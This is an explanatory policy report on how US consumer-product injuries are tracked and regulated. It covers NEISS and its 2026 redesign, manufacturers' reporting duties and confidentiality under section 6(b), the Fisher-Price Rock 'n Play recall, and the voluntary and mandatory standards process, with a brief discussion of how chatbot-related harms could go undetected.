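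When the CPSC wants to know more about an injury, its staff may visit the scene, photograph the product and talk to the family, the police or the coroner. An on-site interview takes about four and a half hours, and one by telephone or internet takes about 20 minutes. Each year the CPSC selects about 7,000 cases for follow-up from hospitals, its most representative source, but it reaches only 1,025 of the people involved and completes 750 investigations, or 11 percent. For the 4,000 cases it selects from other sources, it completes 2,950, or 74 percent. The rates probably differ because people who file complaints leave a phone number, while hospitals normally send no names.

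### What emergency records leave out

NEISS does not measure exposure, so analysts need sales or survey data from other sources to turn its counts into rates. It also omits injuries treated by family doctors or left untreated.

Slow harms are even harder to detect through hospital data, and collecting data from more hospitals would not solve this. A child who absorbs lead from the paint on a toy has no accident to describe and may never visit an emergency room. If a doctor finds the damage years later, the family may have thrown the toy away.

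The codes also identify only types of product, so injuries caused by a defect in one brand of high chair can't be told apart from other high chair injuries unless the coder mentions the brand in the comment. A new kind of product may have to share an existing code until the CPSC creates one for it. The agency's published estimates use 15 broad product groups, from nursery equipment to yard and garden gear, and none is for software. A phone would presumably belong under home communication, entertainment and hobby equipment, whatever the owner was using it for.

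### Self-harm and the end of the All Injury Program

NEISS records intent, but the CPSC's own part of the system covers little self-harm. The agency's coding manual tells hospitals not to report suicide attempts by adults, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records*, a July 2026 investigation. The exclusion does not mention children, so a 14-year-old's self-inflicted cut from a kitchen knife could qualify. An overdose at that age probably would not, because the manual also excludes visits associated with medicines and the special rule on poisonings stops at age five.

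Another program filled much of this gap for 25 years. In 2000 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) agreed with the CPSC to collect data on all injuries at NEISS hospitals, whether or not a product was involved. This All Injury Program was larger than the product survey. In its 2025 filing, the CPSC expected about 700,000 cases from the program that year, with extra questions on 38,000 cases of self-inflicted violence.

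The program did not last the year. In April 2025, Reuters reporter Leah Douglas obtained an email telling hospitals that it was "coming to an end very quickly" because of staff and budget cuts at the CDC. A CPSC spokesperson said the CDC had not directed the agency to stop, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication. But KFF Health News reported in July 2026 that the CDC had halted the collection and not restarted it. As a result, the country lost its main hospital sample of self-harm just as parents and legislators were starting to ask whether chatbots contributed to it.

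### Why a chatbot case would probably go unnoticed

A 15-year-old might take an overdose after months of conversations with a companion chatbot, an AI system designed to keep up a relationship with its user. The emergency doctor would need to know which pills the patient took and when, but might not ask about chatbots, and the patient might not bring them up. Even if the chart mentioned a chatbot, the coordinator would probably leave the case out because it involves a medicine.

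If the teenager had used a kitchen knife instead, the coder could enter the knife as the first product and perhaps the phone as the second, but the chatbot could appear only in the comment. An analyst would find it only by searching the comments for the right word, and could not tell whether the chatbot had encouraged the injury, discouraged it or made no difference.

The small sample makes this worse. Suppose 100 such injuries reach emergency rooms in a year, all qualify for NEISS, and doctors mention the chatbot in one chart out of five. These numbers are invented and fairly generous. The earlier formula still gives a 56 percent chance that none of those 20 charts comes from a hospital in the sample.

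The All Injury Program would have included the overdose in the database, but there would still have been no code for the chatbot. Some patients may also go straight to psychiatric hospitals, which the CPSC excluded from its 1997 sample. If the teenager dies, the death certificate will probably record a suicide and the method. Evidence of the connection to the chatbot seems much more likely to come from a coroner who examines the phone, or a parent who reads the messages and files a complaint, than from NEISS.

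### The redesign of 2026

On July 22, 2026, the agency announced NEISS-R (NEISS-Remodel), a replacement for NEISS that it expects to be fully in effect by the beginning of 2027. CPSC (2026) said it was replacing NEISS because it had designed the system in 1972 for paper records and coding by hand was slow. Also, only about 70 of more than 5,000 emergency departments took part, and 14 states had no participating departments. The agency said the new system would find rare and fast-growing hazards much sooner.

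In the old system, someone reads the records and sends the CPSC only the relevant cases. Under NEISS-R, hospitals would send electronic records to a contractor, KONZA Health, which runs the health data exchange in Kansas. KONZA would filter the records and pass on what the CPSC needs. Its five-year contract is worth up to $15.9 million, or about $3.2 million a year, according to KFF Health News. The CPSC had expected to pay hospitals and coding contractors $6.9 million in 2025. The new system could therefore save a lot of money, though the contract may not cover all of its costs.

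The CPSC wants 100 hospitals across all 50 states. The number of records would rise from about 400,000 a year to 2 million, according to *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* (2026), a client note from the law firm Foley & Lardner. This increase would not necessarily improve detection fivefold, because the 2021 design already called for 100 hospitals. The chance of catching a rare hazard depends on how many of the country's emergency visits the system covers. If the extra records come from a broader definition of a relevant injury, they will do little to help detect a rare defect in a toy, though they could restore some of the data the All Injury Program collected.

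Data quality could also suffer. KFF Health News pointed out that without coders on site, hospital staff may no longer learn which details the CPSC needs. The national estimates depend on choosing hospitals at random within each stratum, but NEISS-R will work only with hospitals connected to a particular federal data-sharing network, which some hospitals have refused to join. If the hospitals that join differ from the rest, collecting more records will not correct the estimates.

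When the CPSC last changed its sample, it ran the old and new samples side by side throughout 2024 so that it could adjust the earlier figures. The announcement of NEISS-R does not mention a similar overlap. Without one, an apparent jump in injuries in 2027 might only reflect the new method.

### The dispute over identifiable records

Most of the public argument has been about privacy. KFF Health News reported that a CPSC official had insisted hospitals give KONZA identifiable information on all emergency patients, including names, addresses and diagnoses. KONZA would then send the CPSC records on more than 10,000 conditions, including vaccine reactions and contact with stingrays, which the agency does not regulate. KONZA's representatives called participation "mandatory" or "required".

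The CPSC's manual tells hospitals to leave out names, birthdates and addresses. Staff do need these details for follow-up investigations, but those make up less than 1 percent of cases. The CPSC improperly released personal information on about 30,000 people between 2017 and 2019. Mass General Brigham in Boston refused to take part. Mary Greeley Medical Center in Iowa had signed a contract in April but was reconsidering after hearing that its NEISS funding was "no longer available".

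The American Hospital Association's *AHA Comment Letter on Consumer Product Safety Commission Agenda and Priorities* (August 12, 2026) said automation could reduce errors and encourage more hospitals to join. But the association asked the CPSC to collect only the minimum necessary data, keep participation voluntary and hold a public comment period. Consumer Reports' *Product Injury Data Should Be Modernized* took a similar position.

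Feldman, the acting chairman, softened the agency's position later that month. Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026) quotes him as saying that NEISS "has been and will remain a voluntary program". The agency blamed the earlier claim on errors in a slide deck. Feldman said KONZA would remove records outside the CPSC's remit and keep patients' contact details in a separate dataset for up to six months, for the rare cases that need an investigation. He defended screening for vaccines by saying that the CPSC regulates drug packaging. That argument is weak, because children do not get vaccines by opening a package at home. He had a better argument for including self-harm, because the agency needs to know, for example, how many carbon monoxide poisonings are deliberate before it blames a generator.

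On September 3, Senator Markey (2026) and 11 other Democrats asked the CPSC to suspend the project. They noted that KONZA's proposed contract promised to delete identifiable records after 30 days, which did not match Feldman's six months. The agency had also suggested that hospitals might break a federal rule against withholding electronic health data, and face penalties of more than $1 million, if they refused. It had since removed that argument from its website without a public correction. The lawmakers feared that patients might avoid emergency care or hide things from their doctors.

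Senator Markey and the others also argued that the CPSC had failed to invite public comment, which the Paperwork Reduction Act requires before an agency collects information from ten or more organizations, even if they take part voluntarily. The CPSC's spokesperson had already acknowledged to KFF Health News that the agency had not yet given the public notice "required by law". Asked about the letter, the spokesperson said only that the agency would respond directly (Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir, 2026, *Democrats Demand Trump Administration Halt Collection of Patients' ER Records*).

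The CPSC fails to reach 85 percent of the hospital patients it selects for follow-up, and contact details might help. But it selects only about 7,000 patients a year, and KONZA would receive names and addresses for millions. A less intrusive design would leave the details with the hospital until an investigator asks for them. The current manual already describes roughly this process, so the agency would also have to find out why so few of those requests lead to an interview.

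### Using AI to look for hazards

The CPSC also wants to use AI to look for injury trends in social media and online reviews as well as official reports. Feldman and Lorenze, then the agency's executive director, described these plans at a public meeting in August 2025. Lorenze said the agency had launched a generative AI system that learns from corrections by agency experts, according to Retail Consumer Products Law, a legal blog. The blog warned that bots and misinformation could produce false alarms, a risk the CPSC acknowledged.

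In *CPSC Should Leverage AI to Modernize Product Safety*, Eli Clemens gives the example of a children's toy whose reviews suddenly fill up with complaints about rashes. Software could alert the agency before anyone filed a formal report. This could help the agency detect obvious defects in popular products sooner. It would help less with hazards that parents do not connect with the product, because they would not mention them in a review.

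A CPSC spokesperson told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that the agency would use AI in NEISS-R to check data quality and look for patterns that suggest a new hazard, according to Route Fifty. KONZA told KFF Health News that it would not use AI to process the records it receives. On November 9, Representative Schakowsky, Senator Blumenthal and two other Democrats sent a second letter, this time questioning the security of patient data under the AI plans and the effect of the changes on future rules. They also asked the CPSC to halt the project, according to Schakowsky's *Schakowsky and Blumenthal Lead Call for Trump Administration to Halt Program* (2026).

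A language model could read every comment in the database and pick out mentions of chatbots without a product code. That would remove one of the obstacles in the 15-year-old's case. But the doctor would still have to ask about the chatbot and write down the answer, and KONZA's filter would have to let the record through.

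## What companies must report, and what the public is not told

Manufacturers often learn about injuries before hospital coders do, because customers call to complain or ask for a refund. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report this kind of information to the CPSC, according to Mondaq. Section 6(b) of the same act restricts what the CPSC can tell the public.

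### What triggers a report, and how soon

According to the CPSC, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report a product that breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. CPSC's *Unregulated Products* says they must report a dangerous product even if no safety standard covers it. Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026) says a company can't wait to report until it has found the cause.

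Suppose a customer complains that a space heater caught fire. The Code of Federal Regulations normally gives the company five working days to get the complaint from an employee who understands it to the person responsible for reporting. If the danger is unclear, the company can take another ten working days to investigate. After that, the CPSC treats the company as knowing everything a diligent investigation would have found. Once the evidence reasonably supports the conclusion that the heater is dangerous, the company must report it within 24 hours. The process should normally take no more than about 16 working days in total.

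The 24-hour reporting deadline took effect in March 1974. CPSC (1974) described the reporting rules as unprecedented in consumer protection. According to CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*, the threshold for reporting is low, and many reports lead to no corrective action because the staff decide the product is not a substantial hazard.

### What late reporting costs

Between March 2018 and October 2022, Johnson Health Tech Trading received at least 874 reports that its treadmills, made in China and Vietnam, had unexpectedly sped up, stopped or changed speed. At least 71 of those reports involved injuries. The company changed its production twice in 2021 to reduce the danger but, according to the CPSC's charges, did not report the problem immediately as the law requires. It recalled the treadmills in October 2022. CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*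 (2026) announced the settlement in August 2026, almost four years after the recall. The penalty comes to about $19,300 per report, or about $238,000 per injury report.

The $16.875 million penalty is close to the legal maximum. The law allows up to $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations, so a company reaches the limit at its 143rd violation and pays nothing for later ones. *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026) notes that Johnson had already paid two penalties for similar failures. The settlement therefore also requires a permanent product safety post, annual audits and three years of sworn reports to the agency.

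In 2026, the CPSC obtained several other large penalties for late reporting. Clorox agreed to pay $14.15 million over cleaning products contaminated with bacteria, according to Senator Peter Welch's *Consumer Advocacy and Protection (CAP) Act of 2026* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Shimano, Inc. and Shimano North America Holding, Inc. Agree to Settle* (2026) reports an $11.5 million penalty over bicycle cranksets. Daikin agreed to pay $8.5 million over a fire hazard.

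Welch's bill would remove the limit on total penalties for a series of violations and raise the basic maximum penalty for each violation from $100,000, before adjustment for inflation, to $250,000. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Mullin Introduce Legislation to Enhance Consumer Protection* (2026) announced a House version on November 20.

A higher penalty limit would make little difference to a company that cannot pay. Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey importer, sold about 33,570 portable air conditioners between 2008 and 2014. Prosecutors alleged that it knew of about 16 fires by July 2010 but told the CPSC about only two that November. Investigators eventually linked the machines to a death, and the company pleaded guilty in 2025. Retail Consumer Products Law's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026) puts the total cost to the company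 at more than $24 million, including an $8 million criminal fine and a civil penalty of $16.025 million. The government had cut the civil penalty to $100,000 because the company could not pay, according to Crowell & Moring's *When Silence Speaks* (2025). The company has since closed, so the criminal fine may be hard to collect too.

Gunmakers have no duty to report defects, because in the 1970s Congress barred the CPSC from regulating firearms. Cavataro's *Regulating Guns as Products* describes a trigger defect in Remington's Model 700 rifle. In 1979 a company safety subcommittee estimated that at least 20,000 of these rifles would fire if the owner just released the safety catch. Remington received hundreds of complaints but did nothing about the defect until a legal settlement in 2013. A reporting duty might not have changed Remington's behavior, but it would have made it illegal to leave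 the defect unreported for decades.

### Why the CPSC cannot simply name the product

Before the CPSC publishes anything that would readily identify a manufacturer, it must normally send the company a summary and allow 15 days for comments. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that releasing it is fair and serves the purposes of the act. If the company disputes the information and the CPSC still wants to publish it, the agency must normally give another five days' notice. The company can then ask a federal court to block the release.

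The law protects a company's own section 15(b) report more strictly. U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information* generally allows the CPSC to release such a report only if the agency has filed a formal complaint about the product, accepted a settlement, obtained the company's consent, or published a finding that public health and safety requires disclosure. These limits do not apply if the agency has reasonable cause to believe that the product violates a safety rule. But often no safety rule covers a new kind of product, so reports about the hazards regulators understand least may be the most likely to stay secret.

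Congress added most of these restrictions in 1981. In 2008 it shortened the first notice period from 30 days to 15 and added the option of a public health finding.

There are good reasons for some confidentiality. Many reported products turn out not to need a recall, so a public list of them could frighten parents away from safe products and ruin a small company over a false alarm. The law firm Mintz (2020) also notes that companies fear misleading disclosures will damage their reputations. A company might report sooner if it knew the report would not immediately become news.

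The last argument is the weakest, because the law already requires companies to report, and Johnson did not report on time despite section 6(b). But confidentiality may still matter to a company that doubts it will be caught for not reporting, and nobody can easily count the reports that companies would have withheld without it.

Critics think the restrictions lead to deaths. "People die because of Section 6(b)," Elliot Kaye, a former CPSC chairman, told Congress in 2019. David Friedman, who once led the federal highway safety agency, said the agency had been able to press for the recall of millions of Takata airbags because it was free to share what it knew.

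Felcher (2007), a Harvard lecturer, told a House subcommittee about a television that caught fire in 1998 and killed two children. The manufacturer's engineers had found the design flaw six months earlier, and reports of burning sets had been arriving for years. The company contacted the CPSC the morning after the fire, before it knew about the deaths, and agreed to a recall on condition that it notify owners by letter, with no public announcement. At least 45 more sets burned before a second, public recall in 2003. Felcher blamed section 6(b) for the parents not knowing of the danger, but acknowledged that the agency may have had nothing to tell them before the fire because the company had not reported the problem. The later fires are therefore better evidence against secrecy than the two deaths, which point more to the company's late reporting.

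### SaferProducts.gov

Congress created a partial exception to section 6(b) in 2008, when it told the CPSC to build a public, searchable database of safety reports. The database, SaferProducts.gov, opened in 2011. Consumers, doctors and officials can submit reports that name the product, and the CPSC can publish them without following the section 6(b) procedure. Companies can review and comment on the reports through an online portal, according to IADC's *Product Brief The US Consumer Product Safety Commission*. The CPSC warns users that it does not guarantee the database's accuracy.

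Congress did not extend this exemption to companies' own section 15(b) reports. Other parents may be able to read a complaint that a parent sends to the government, but probably not one sent only to the manufacturer.

### The Rock 'n Play sleeper

In October 2012 a mother called Fisher-Price, a Mattel subsidiary, about its Rock 'n Play sleeper. A year earlier her two-month-old son had stopped breathing in it until she picked him up. She was expecting another baby and wanted to know whether the design had changed. The company offered her a refund and told her that some newer models had more padding. An employee later closed the case, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a staff report based on company documents and interviews.

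The Rock 'n Play sleeper held a baby on its back at an angle of 30 degrees. Pediatricians recommended a firm, flat surface for sleep, and studies had already warned about babies sleeping in car seats. Between August 2008 and February 2009, Fisher-Price's own safety committee called three times for research on the baby's position. The company consulted one doctor, who was not a pediatrician, and tested the sleeper at home with 62 infants. It launched the product in October 2009 without research showing that the angle was safe for sleep, and the law did not require any.

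In June 2010 the Australian consumer regulator told Fisher-Price that babies should not be left in the product without constant supervision. In May 2011 a British midwives' organization warned against using it as a cot. Canada would not allow the company to market it as a sleeper, and Fisher-Price decided in July 2011 to stop selling it there, while American sales continued to grow.

In December 2012 Fisher-Price received a report that a 15-week-old had died in a Rock 'n Play in September 2011. The autopsy had found no specific cause. Two months later Roy Benaroch, an American pediatrician, wrote to the company that the Rock 'n Play was unsafe for routine sleep. Fisher-Price replied that the product met all applicable standards and suggested that worried parents consult a pediatrician.

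The CPSC had also received reports of injuries or deaths as early as 2012, but it did not raise concerns with Fisher-Price until February 2018. On February 16, the company told the agency that it knew of 14 deaths but denied that the product had caused them, pointing to factors such as extra bedding and babies rolling over. The same day, CPSC staff preparing a briefing found their own count was 17, and one official wrote, "Holy cow! We need to discuss this."

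In April 2018 Fisher-Price presented a consultant's analysis estimating that babies were less likely to die in a Rock 'n Play than in a crib. The CPSC rejected the comparison. The consultant had used sales figures to estimate how many cribs were in use, but families hand cribs down and buy them secondhand. If more babies slept in cribs than the analysis assumed, the death rate in cribs was lower than it estimated, and the Rock 'n Play compared less favorably.

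On May 31, 2018, the CPSC warned the public that babies had died in inclined sleepers and advised parents to use the restraints. It did not name the Rock 'n Play or Fisher-Price. The agency then hired Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher, to study whether the angle made babies more likely to roll over and suffocate. The study cost $248,000. Fisher-Price had sold about $35 million worth of Rock 'n Plays in 2017.

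In early 2019 the CPSC sent Consumer Reports a set of injury data and forgot to remove the names of manufacturers and products. The agency asked the magazine to destroy the data, but it refused. Consumer Reports found at least 29 deaths linked to Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play and asked the CPSC for comment on April 1. That day the agency told Fisher-Price that it planned to issue a public warning, and gave the company 24 hours to respond instead of the usual 15 days.

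On April 4, Fisher-Price offered to stop selling the sleeper and send owners a new warning label, but the CPSC wanted refunds. The CPSC published its warning on April 5, naming the product and citing ten deaths. On April 12, it announced a recall of about 4.7 million sleepers, by then citing more than 30 deaths.

The committee's staff concluded that the recall happened only because of the accidental release. Robert Kaye, the CPSC's compliance director, gave two other reasons, Mannen's preliminary findings and further reports of deaths. All three probably contributed, but the timing suggests the release made a large difference. In her final report, in September 2019, Mannen concluded that none of the inclined sleepers her team tested was safe for infant sleep.

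Section 6(b) can explain only part of the delay. More than six years passed between the first known death and the CPSC's alarm in February 2018. Another 14 months passed before the public learned the product's name. Even for those 14 months, the committee staff seem to overstate the law's effect when they say the CPSC could not release any information without lengthy proceedings. In April 2019 the agency invoked the public health exception and published a warning within four days. It could have tried this a year earlier, although its evidence was weaker then and Fisher-Price might have sued.

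The committee opened its investigation in August 2019 and published its findings in June 2021. It recommended that Congress repeal section 6(b) and make companies prove that new kinds of infant products are safe before selling them. *Oversight Hearing Reveals Previously Unknown Infant Deaths* (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, 2021) reports that the accompanying hearing uncovered more deaths in the Rock 'n Play.

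That same month the CPSC adopted a rule limiting the angle of infant sleep products to ten degrees. In May 2022 Congress banned inclined sleepers above that angle through the Safe Sleep for Babies Act, but it did not repeal section 6(b). When the CPSC repeated the recall announcement in January 2023, it knew of about 100 deaths in the Rock 'n Play, at least eight of them after the original recall.

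### When silence pays

A company that finds a possible hazard has a financial reason to keep quiet if

p × F < q × C

Here p is the chance that the CPSC finds out, F is the penalty, q is the chance that reporting leads to a recall, and C is the cost of the recall. The left side is the expected penalty for not reporting, and the right side is the expected cost of a recall after reporting.

The numbers below are invented, except for the current maximum penalty of $17.15 million. A recall would cost $20 million in the first three rows and $50 million in the last. A report has a 50% chance of leading to a recall.

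| Situation | Chance of discovery | Penalty | Expected penalty | Expected recall cost | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current maximum | 30% | $17.15 million | $5.1 million | $10 million | Silence |
| Better detection | 70% | $17.15 million | $12 million | $10 million | Reporting |
| No limit on a series; 200 violations at $250,000 | 30% | $50 million | $15 million | $10 million | Reporting |
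| Expensive recall, certain discovery | 100% | $17.15 million | $17.15 million | $25 million | Silence |

Better detection or a higher penalty can therefore make reporting cheaper than not reporting. But under the current penalty limit, even certain detection would not do so if the expected cost of a recall exceeds $17.15 million.

This simple version leaves out some costs of silence. A company that is caught will probably have to recall the product anyway. In the first row, adding a 30 percent chance of a $20 million recall raises the expected cost of silence to about $11.1 million, which makes reporting slightly cheaper. Lawsuits would raise that cost further. But the company keeps earning money while it stays silent, and about $1.2 million in extra profit would make silence cheaper again. The Rock 'n Play brought in at least $200 million over ten years. CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice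 of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* lists the maximum civil penalty in the product's last years on sale as $16.025 million, about 8 percent of that revenue.

The chance that the CPSC discovers an unreported hazard may be low. The hospital sample can easily miss a rare hazard, and the agency has fewer staff than it did a few years ago. Prosecuting executives could make companies more likely to report even if detection did not improve, since the person who decides to stay silent would risk prison. Risk Management Magazine reports that in the past two years the agency has pursued criminal sanctions against individual executives for the first time. CPSC (2026) also promoted its criminal enforcement in October.

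None of this proves that companies make the calculation. Fisher-Price's employees may have believed the sleeper was safe, and the company did report deaths to the CPSC. But sales of $35 million a year gave the company a strong reason to accept the reassuring explanation for each death.

### When the maker holds the record of use

Johnson had all 874 reports about its treadmills, while each person who fell off one knew only about their own fall. But people outside the company could see that a treadmill had changed speed and tell the CPSC. A chatbot's user may not recognize the harm, and if the user dies, the family may not be able to unlock the phone. The operator, the company that makes the chatbot available, may have every conversation on its servers and be able to search for similar cases among millions of users. If the operator doesn't disclose the harm, outsiders could be far less likely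 to discover it than they would be with a treadmill.

A reporting duty modeled on section 15(b) would not be enough for such a product. The ten-day investigation starts when information reaches an employee who can understand it, so an operator could avoid triggering it by not examining its records. The law would also have to require the operator to keep those records for a set period, search them for signs of serious harm and let an outside body check a sample. The outside body would also need figures on use, because a death rate can depend heavily on the company's estimate of exposure, as the dispute over cribs showed.

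## Voluntary and mandatory safety standards

A company's hazard report may lead to the recall of one product, but changing how every company makes that type of product requires a standard. In the United States, an industry body often first writes a voluntary standard, which may later become mandatory.

### How ASTM writes a standard

Many voluntary standards for consumer products come from ASTM International, a private organization. Suppose an engineer there proposes that every high chair should have a strap between the child's legs. A small task group, which is open to people who aren't ASTM members, drafts the wording. A subcommittee then votes on the draft, and if it passes, the main committee votes on it.

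Under ASTM International's *Regulations Governing ASTM Technical Committees* (2023), voters fall into four classes: producers, business users, consumers and their advocates, and a general group that includes government and testing laboratories. Producers may not hold more than half of the official votes. Each company or organization gets one official vote, no matter how many of its employees join.

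ASTM International requires at least 60 percent of official voters to return a ballot (*Balloting and Handling Negative Votes*, 2026). A proposal needs two-thirds of the votes in the subcommittee and 90 percent in the main committee. If 20 manufacturers and 20 other members all vote at both stages, it needs 27 yes votes in the subcommittee and 36 in the main committee, so 14 opponents can stop it at the first stage and five at the second. Manufacturers can therefore easily block a strict standard, though they can't pass a weak one on their own. Consumer advocates can also block a weak standard if enough of them have time to take part.

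The subcommittee must also resolve each no vote individually. The voter may withdraw it, perhaps after a small change in wording, or the subcommittee can decide by a two-thirds vote to dismiss the objection as unpersuasive or unrelated. Otherwise the item comes off the ballot. One member with a good argument can therefore send a draft back, even without an official vote. Committees must review each standard in full every five years.

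### How injury data reaches the committee

CPSC staff bring the committees much of their evidence. They review deaths, injuries and recent recalls with ASTM subcommittees to find hazards that a standard misses, and they help develop and check new tests, according to CPSC's *Voluntary Standards Tracking and Access Report*. Some staff have approval to vote. In fiscal 2025, CPSC staff worked on voluntary standards for 92 products or hazards, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Report*. Staff were also due to attend an ASTM task group meeting in April 2026, according to CPSC's *ASTM F15 Ad Hoc Language Task Group* (2026).

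Mays (2024), the chair of ASTM's F15 committee on consumer products, complained in *CPSC's Data Cloaked in Secrecy Hurts More than Just Consumers* that committees wait months for the CPSC to share a selection of incidents, and that it removes the brand, the model and other useful details. Section 6(b) is one reason, but the agency also withholds data while it is investigating a product or considering a rule. Mays called the result circular because missing data delays the voluntary standard, and the CPSC then cites the lack of a standard as a reason to write its own.

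The complaint is plausible, though Mays has an interest in defending ASTM's work. A committee that can't find out which latch broke will struggle to write a test for latches.

### The test Congress added in 1981

In 1970 a national commission called industry self-regulation "patently inadequate", as Cavataro recounts, and two years later Congress created the CPSC. In 1981 Congress moved part of the way back. Since then, the agency has had to rely on a voluntary standard instead of issuing its own whenever two conditions hold, according to U.S. Code's *15 USC 2056*:

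1. Compliance with the voluntary standard would eliminate the risk of injury or adequately reduce it.
2. Firms are likely to comply substantially.

The section does not set a numerical threshold for "adequately" or "substantially". A standard that cuts deaths from ten a year to two might pass or fail, depending on whether the CPSC thinks companies could cheaply prevent the last two. If both conditions hold after the agency has begun to write a rule, it must stop. Since 1990 it has been able to stop only for a standard that already exists in its final, approved form, so an industry cannot end a rulemaking by promising to adopt a standard later.

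The second condition is hard to check. The law requires the CPSC to monitor compliance, but GAO, the congressional audit office, found in 2012 that the agency's databases did not identify which products had voluntary standards. The CPSC also can't force a company to follow a voluntary standard, though it can seek a recall if ignoring the standard makes a product a substantial hazard.

When a voluntary standard falls short, the agency still has to justify a mandatory one. U.S. Code's *Banning of inclined sleepers for infants*, an extract that also covers the general rulemaking procedure, lists what the CPSC must find:

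- The rule, including its start date, is reasonably necessary to eliminate or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury.
- The rule is in the public interest.
- Any voluntary standard that the industry has adopted for the risk is unlikely to reduce it adequately, or firms are unlikely to comply substantially.
- The expected benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs.
- The rule is the least burdensome one that would prevent or adequately reduce the risk.
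- For a ban, no feasible standard would adequately protect the public.

It must also make findings about the nature of the risk, the number of products affected, the public's need for them and how to limit disruption to business. It must include a full analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives with the rule.

Standards committees include engineers who know the product, and they can often finish before the agency would. But an industry can also delay a mandatory rule by repeatedly making modest improvements, each of which gives the CPSC something new to evaluate. The agency's regulations (*16 C.F.R. Subpart A*) say it may postpone a rule and ask the standards body for a revision if the existing standard needs only a few changes. This can save years if the committee agrees, but it can add years of delay if the committee refuses.

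### Cribs

The federal crib rule of 1973 limited the gap between slats to 2⅜ inches, and a 1976 rule covered smaller cribs. Neither rule dealt adequately with hardware that wore out. On a drop-side crib, one side slides down so that a parent can lift the baby out more easily. If the plastic hardware breaks or a parent assembles it wrongly, the side can come away from the mattress, and a baby can roll into the gap and suffocate. By 2010 the CPSC had linked drop-side cribs to at least 32 deaths since 2000.

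In May 1998, sixteen-month-old Danny Keysar was asleep in a portable crib at a child care home in Chicago when its side rail collapsed and strangled him. The manufacturer and the CPSC had recalled the model five years earlier. Danny's parents founded the charity Kids In Danger, and ten years after his death Congress named part of the CPSIA after him. Weintraub (2018) recalls in *The Groundbreaking Impact of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act* that before the act, companies did not have to test children's products before selling them, and that the industry's voluntary standards had not prevented the recall of millions of cribs.

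ASTM stopped allowing traditional drop-side cribs in its standard in late 2009. The CPSC made that change binding with a rule in December 2010, and from June 28, 2011, companies could no longer make or sell the cribs. Child care centers and hotels had until the end of 2012 to replace theirs.

The U.S. Code's *Standards and consumer registration of durable nursery products* also covers used cribs, so a secondhand dealer can't sell an old drop-side. The refrigerator standard of the 1950s didn't cover used refrigerators, and children went on dying in old models. Parents can still use an old crib they already own, though. To help recalls reach parents, the law requires makers of nursery products to include a postage-paid registration card and keep the owner's details for at least six years. A card might have helped in Danny's case if the child care home had filled it in.

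### How section 104 turns a voluntary standard into law

Section 104 of the CPSIA covers durable products for children under five, such as cribs, high chairs and strollers. The CPSC consults consumer groups, manufacturers and independent engineers to assess the voluntary standard for each product. It must then issue a mandatory standard that is substantially the same as the voluntary one, or stricter if that would further reduce the risk of injury. Congress told the CPSC to finish standards for at least two types of product every six months.

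Section 104 requires the CPSC to make a good voluntary standard mandatory, whereas under the 1981 test such a standard prevents the agency from issuing a mandatory one. Under section 104, the agency also doesn't need to show that the benefits justify the costs or that the rule is the least burdensome option.

When ASTM revises a standard that the CPSC has adopted, the new version becomes mandatory 180 days after ASTM notifies the agency, unless the CPSC decides within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. In 2026, for example, the CPSC moved to replace the 2022 version of the standard for baby gates with ASTM's 2025 version, effective July 19 unless someone filed a significant objection by May 1. The agency can also set stricter requirements than ASTM's, as it did for nursing pillows in October 2024.

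Section 102 of the CPSIA created the independent testing requirement for cribs and other children's products. The act also made ASTM's toy standard, F963, mandatory. The private ballot described above can therefore change federal law, which makes it more important who votes.

### Baby walkers before and after each standard

A baby walker is a seat on a wheeled frame, and a baby in one can roll to a staircase and fall down it. The CPSC began work on a mandatory rule in 1994. ASTM then revised its voluntary standard in 1997 to require that a walker either be too wide for a standard doorway or stop when a wheel goes over the edge of a step. In 2002 the CPSC ended its rulemaking because of the ASTM standard, as the 1981 test required. In 2010 it issued a mandatory standard with stricter tests under section 104.

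*Infant Walker–Related Injuries in the United States* (Sims et al., 2018) uses NEISS data to estimate how many children under 15 months were treated for these injuries in emergency departments.

| Comparison | Main change in standards | Change in injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 2003 | Voluntary stair-fall requirement, 1997 | From 20,650 to about 3,200 a year, down 84.5% |
| Four years before the 2010 rule and four years after | Mandatory standard, 2010 | Yearly average down 22.7% |

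Most of the decline therefore came before the mandatory standard. But the voluntary standard doesn't account for all of it, because pediatricians were also warning parents about walkers and many families were buying stationary activity centers instead. The percentages also don't show that the mandatory standard was less effective, because by 2010 there were far fewer injuries left to prevent, and some of those probably involved old walkers that neither standard could change. The CPSC's unfinished rule may also have pushed the industry to act in 1997, so the decline is only partly a success for voluntary action.

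### The window cord rule that a court struck down

Young children can strangle in the cords that raise and lower blinds. The industry's first voluntary standard dates from 1996. Its 2018 revision largely removed hazardous cords from stock blinds, which companies make in advance, but still allowed them on custom blinds, which accounted for 44 percent of units sold. In November 2022 the CPSC voted unanimously to apply much the same limits to custom blinds, which would need to have no cords, cords a child couldn't reach, or cords of eight inches or less.

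The Window Covering Manufacturers Association sued, and on September 12, 2023 a federal appeals court struck the rule down. The court's opinion, *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Pan, 2023), nonetheless accepted the CPSC's finding that the voluntary standard was inadequate. For example, some products relied on a device that fixes a looped cord tightly to the wall, but parents could leave it uninstalled, and the CPSC knew of injuries on blinds where it was in place.

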